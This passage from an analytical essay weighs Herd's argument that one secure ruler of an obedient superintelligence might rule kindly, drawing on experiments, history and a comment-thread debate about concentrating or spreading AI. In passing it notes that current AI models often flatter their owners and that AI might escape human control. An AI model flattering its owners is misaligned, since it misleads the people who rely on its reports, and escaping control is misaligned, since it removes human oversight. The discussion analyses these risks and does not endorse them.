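Nobody has measured these percentages, but we can calculate how much selection the commenter's guess requires. Suppose again that a trait and success in gaining power both follow bell curves, and that 10,000 people compete for each post. The cruelest 1 percent of people would make up 10 percent of post-holders if the correlation between cruelty and success were about 0.28. That is more than the slight advantage Landay and Harms found for psychopathic tendencies, so the commenter has not obviously underestimated selection.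 The share of people who are dangerously cruel to begin with matters more. If it were 5 percent, the same correlation would make them about 29 percent of post-holders.

### Less fear, but also less restraint

The main premises of Herd's argument have very different kinds of support:

| Premise | Relevant evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing power makes rulers worse | Some insecure leaders sidelined skilled subordinates, and dictators purge rivals | Experiments and history |
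| Rulers who need nothing from people will be generous | People gave more to partners with no power than to partners with a little, but oil-rich states have a poor political record | One paper's experiments, and history |
| Fear, greed and ignorance caused most past harm | Famines and the Congo fit, but ideological killings fit less well | History |
| A ruler can do without accountability | Mayors and laboratory leaders behaved worse without it | Experiments and audits, mostly against the premise |
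| The AI will tell its owner the truth | Current models often flatter, and nobody has tested a superintelligence | Data on current AI only |
| Long safety makes powerful people kinder | Nobody has held power this secure | None |

The premise about fear has reasonable support, but only for some people. In Maner and Mead's experiments, insecurity led leaders to harm their groups only if the leaders wanted dominance. People who seize control of the world probably want dominance, so the finding may apply to them better than to most leaders.

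However, power that nobody can challenge removes restraint as well as fear. A general who could depose a dictator gives the dictator a reason to purge the army, but also a reason to limit his abuses. If AI made the general harmless, both reasons would disappear. Maner and Mead varied only how secure leaders were, so their results cannot show what happens when leaders also stop being accountable. The evidence that people behave worse without accountability is stronger than the evidence that they behave better without fear.

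Herd could reply that the Brazilian mayors stole because they wanted money, and that a ruler who already had everything would have no reason to steal. That is a good answer about theft, but accountability also restrains people who want revenge, obedience, sex or the triumph of their beliefs. More wealth does not satisfy these desires, and a ruler can pursue all of them at other people's expense.

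People can hold power securely and still be accountable. A judge with lifetime tenure is secure, but must give reasons for each ruling, and a higher court can overturn it. If Herd is right that fear causes most of the harm, protecting powerful people from violent overthrow while letting others reverse their decisions might provide most of the benefit he hopes for without relying on the ruler's character.

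The best experimental support for Herd comes from *Less power or powerless?* (2008). It used a version of the ultimatum game from Gwinn's second experiment, in which the recipient can refuse the proposed split. Proposers offered less as recipients' power shrank, but offers rose again when recipients had no power at all. The proposers seemed to stop seeing the situation as a contest and start feeling responsible for the other player. Recipients did not expect this, and preferred to have some power.

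This result is a reason not to assume that conduct keeps getting worse as power grows, since the trend might reverse at the extreme. But the players made brief decisions about money, and feeling responsible for a stranger in a game may not last through decades of rule. The offers also rose from a low level, so the higher ones were not necessarily generous. In the Swiss money games, the followers had no power to refuse either, and many leaders still took more at their expense.

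Hereditary rulers are another partial test, because heirs do not have to fight their way to the top. The commenter who estimated 1 and 10 percent also looked at those who had lived under little pressure, and judged that about half had ruled fairly well, while the rest had served the nobles around them and neglected everyone else. But the commenter did not list the rulers or explain how to judge them, and another reader noted that blaming a king's advisers is an old way of excusing the king.

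### Would many owners be more dangerous than one?

Giving everyone an obedient superintelligence could be worse than having a single ruler, even if that ruler would probably behave badly, but sharing control might be safer even if most rulers would be kind. Herd says he would be undecided between concentrating AI and spreading it if AI could not escape human control. He thinks the risk of escape grows as more groups race to build AI, so his case for concentration does not depend only on power improving its holder.

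Herd's main worry about spreading AI is that its owners could use it to invent weapons or build stronger AI. He compares AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear weapon. To be safe, the world would need a defense against every new weapon, or surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would have the absolute power that sharing AI was meant to prevent. In an earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he thought humanity might survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under different governments.

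cousin_it replies that defenses improve too. One person's AI might design a virus in a basement, but another's could find the cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. cousin_it also argues that sharing power has worked before, since the famines that killed millions in India under British rule did not recur after independence. That is a good argument for governments that answer to their people. It is a weak argument for sharing dangerous technology, because voters cannot use a ballot to start a plague.

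Suppose a million people own such AI, and each has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is about 1 percent a year, or 63 percent over a century. If better defenses made each person 100 times less likely to cause one, the risk over a century would fall to about 1 percent. The argument depends on how good the defenses would be, which neither writer can show.

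With a single ruler, much of the risk depends on who gets the position, and the wrong person could stay in power permanently. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that people who gained power through AI would probably use it to entrench themselves. Even if Herd is right that few people want to lock in their values, a ruler can keep an open mind and still make sure that nobody can remove him.

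People can use an AI without controlling it, so there are options besides one owner and millions of owners. AI companies already sell access to the public while blocking some dangerous requests. One reader of the debate suggested keeping this arrangement for superintelligence, but choosing the restrictions more democratically and making it much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to take over the system. This would address the fear of homemade weapons without giving anyone a perfectly obedient AI, although nobody has shown how to make such a system impossible to seize. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one ruler, and a group under democratic direction would be better still.

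Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about 10,000 to one million people should share power if the only aim is to have enough different moral views for a near-best future. The estimate leaves out fairness and the risk that worse people seize power, both of which would probably raise the number. Ten thousand people would be about one in 800,000 of the world's population.
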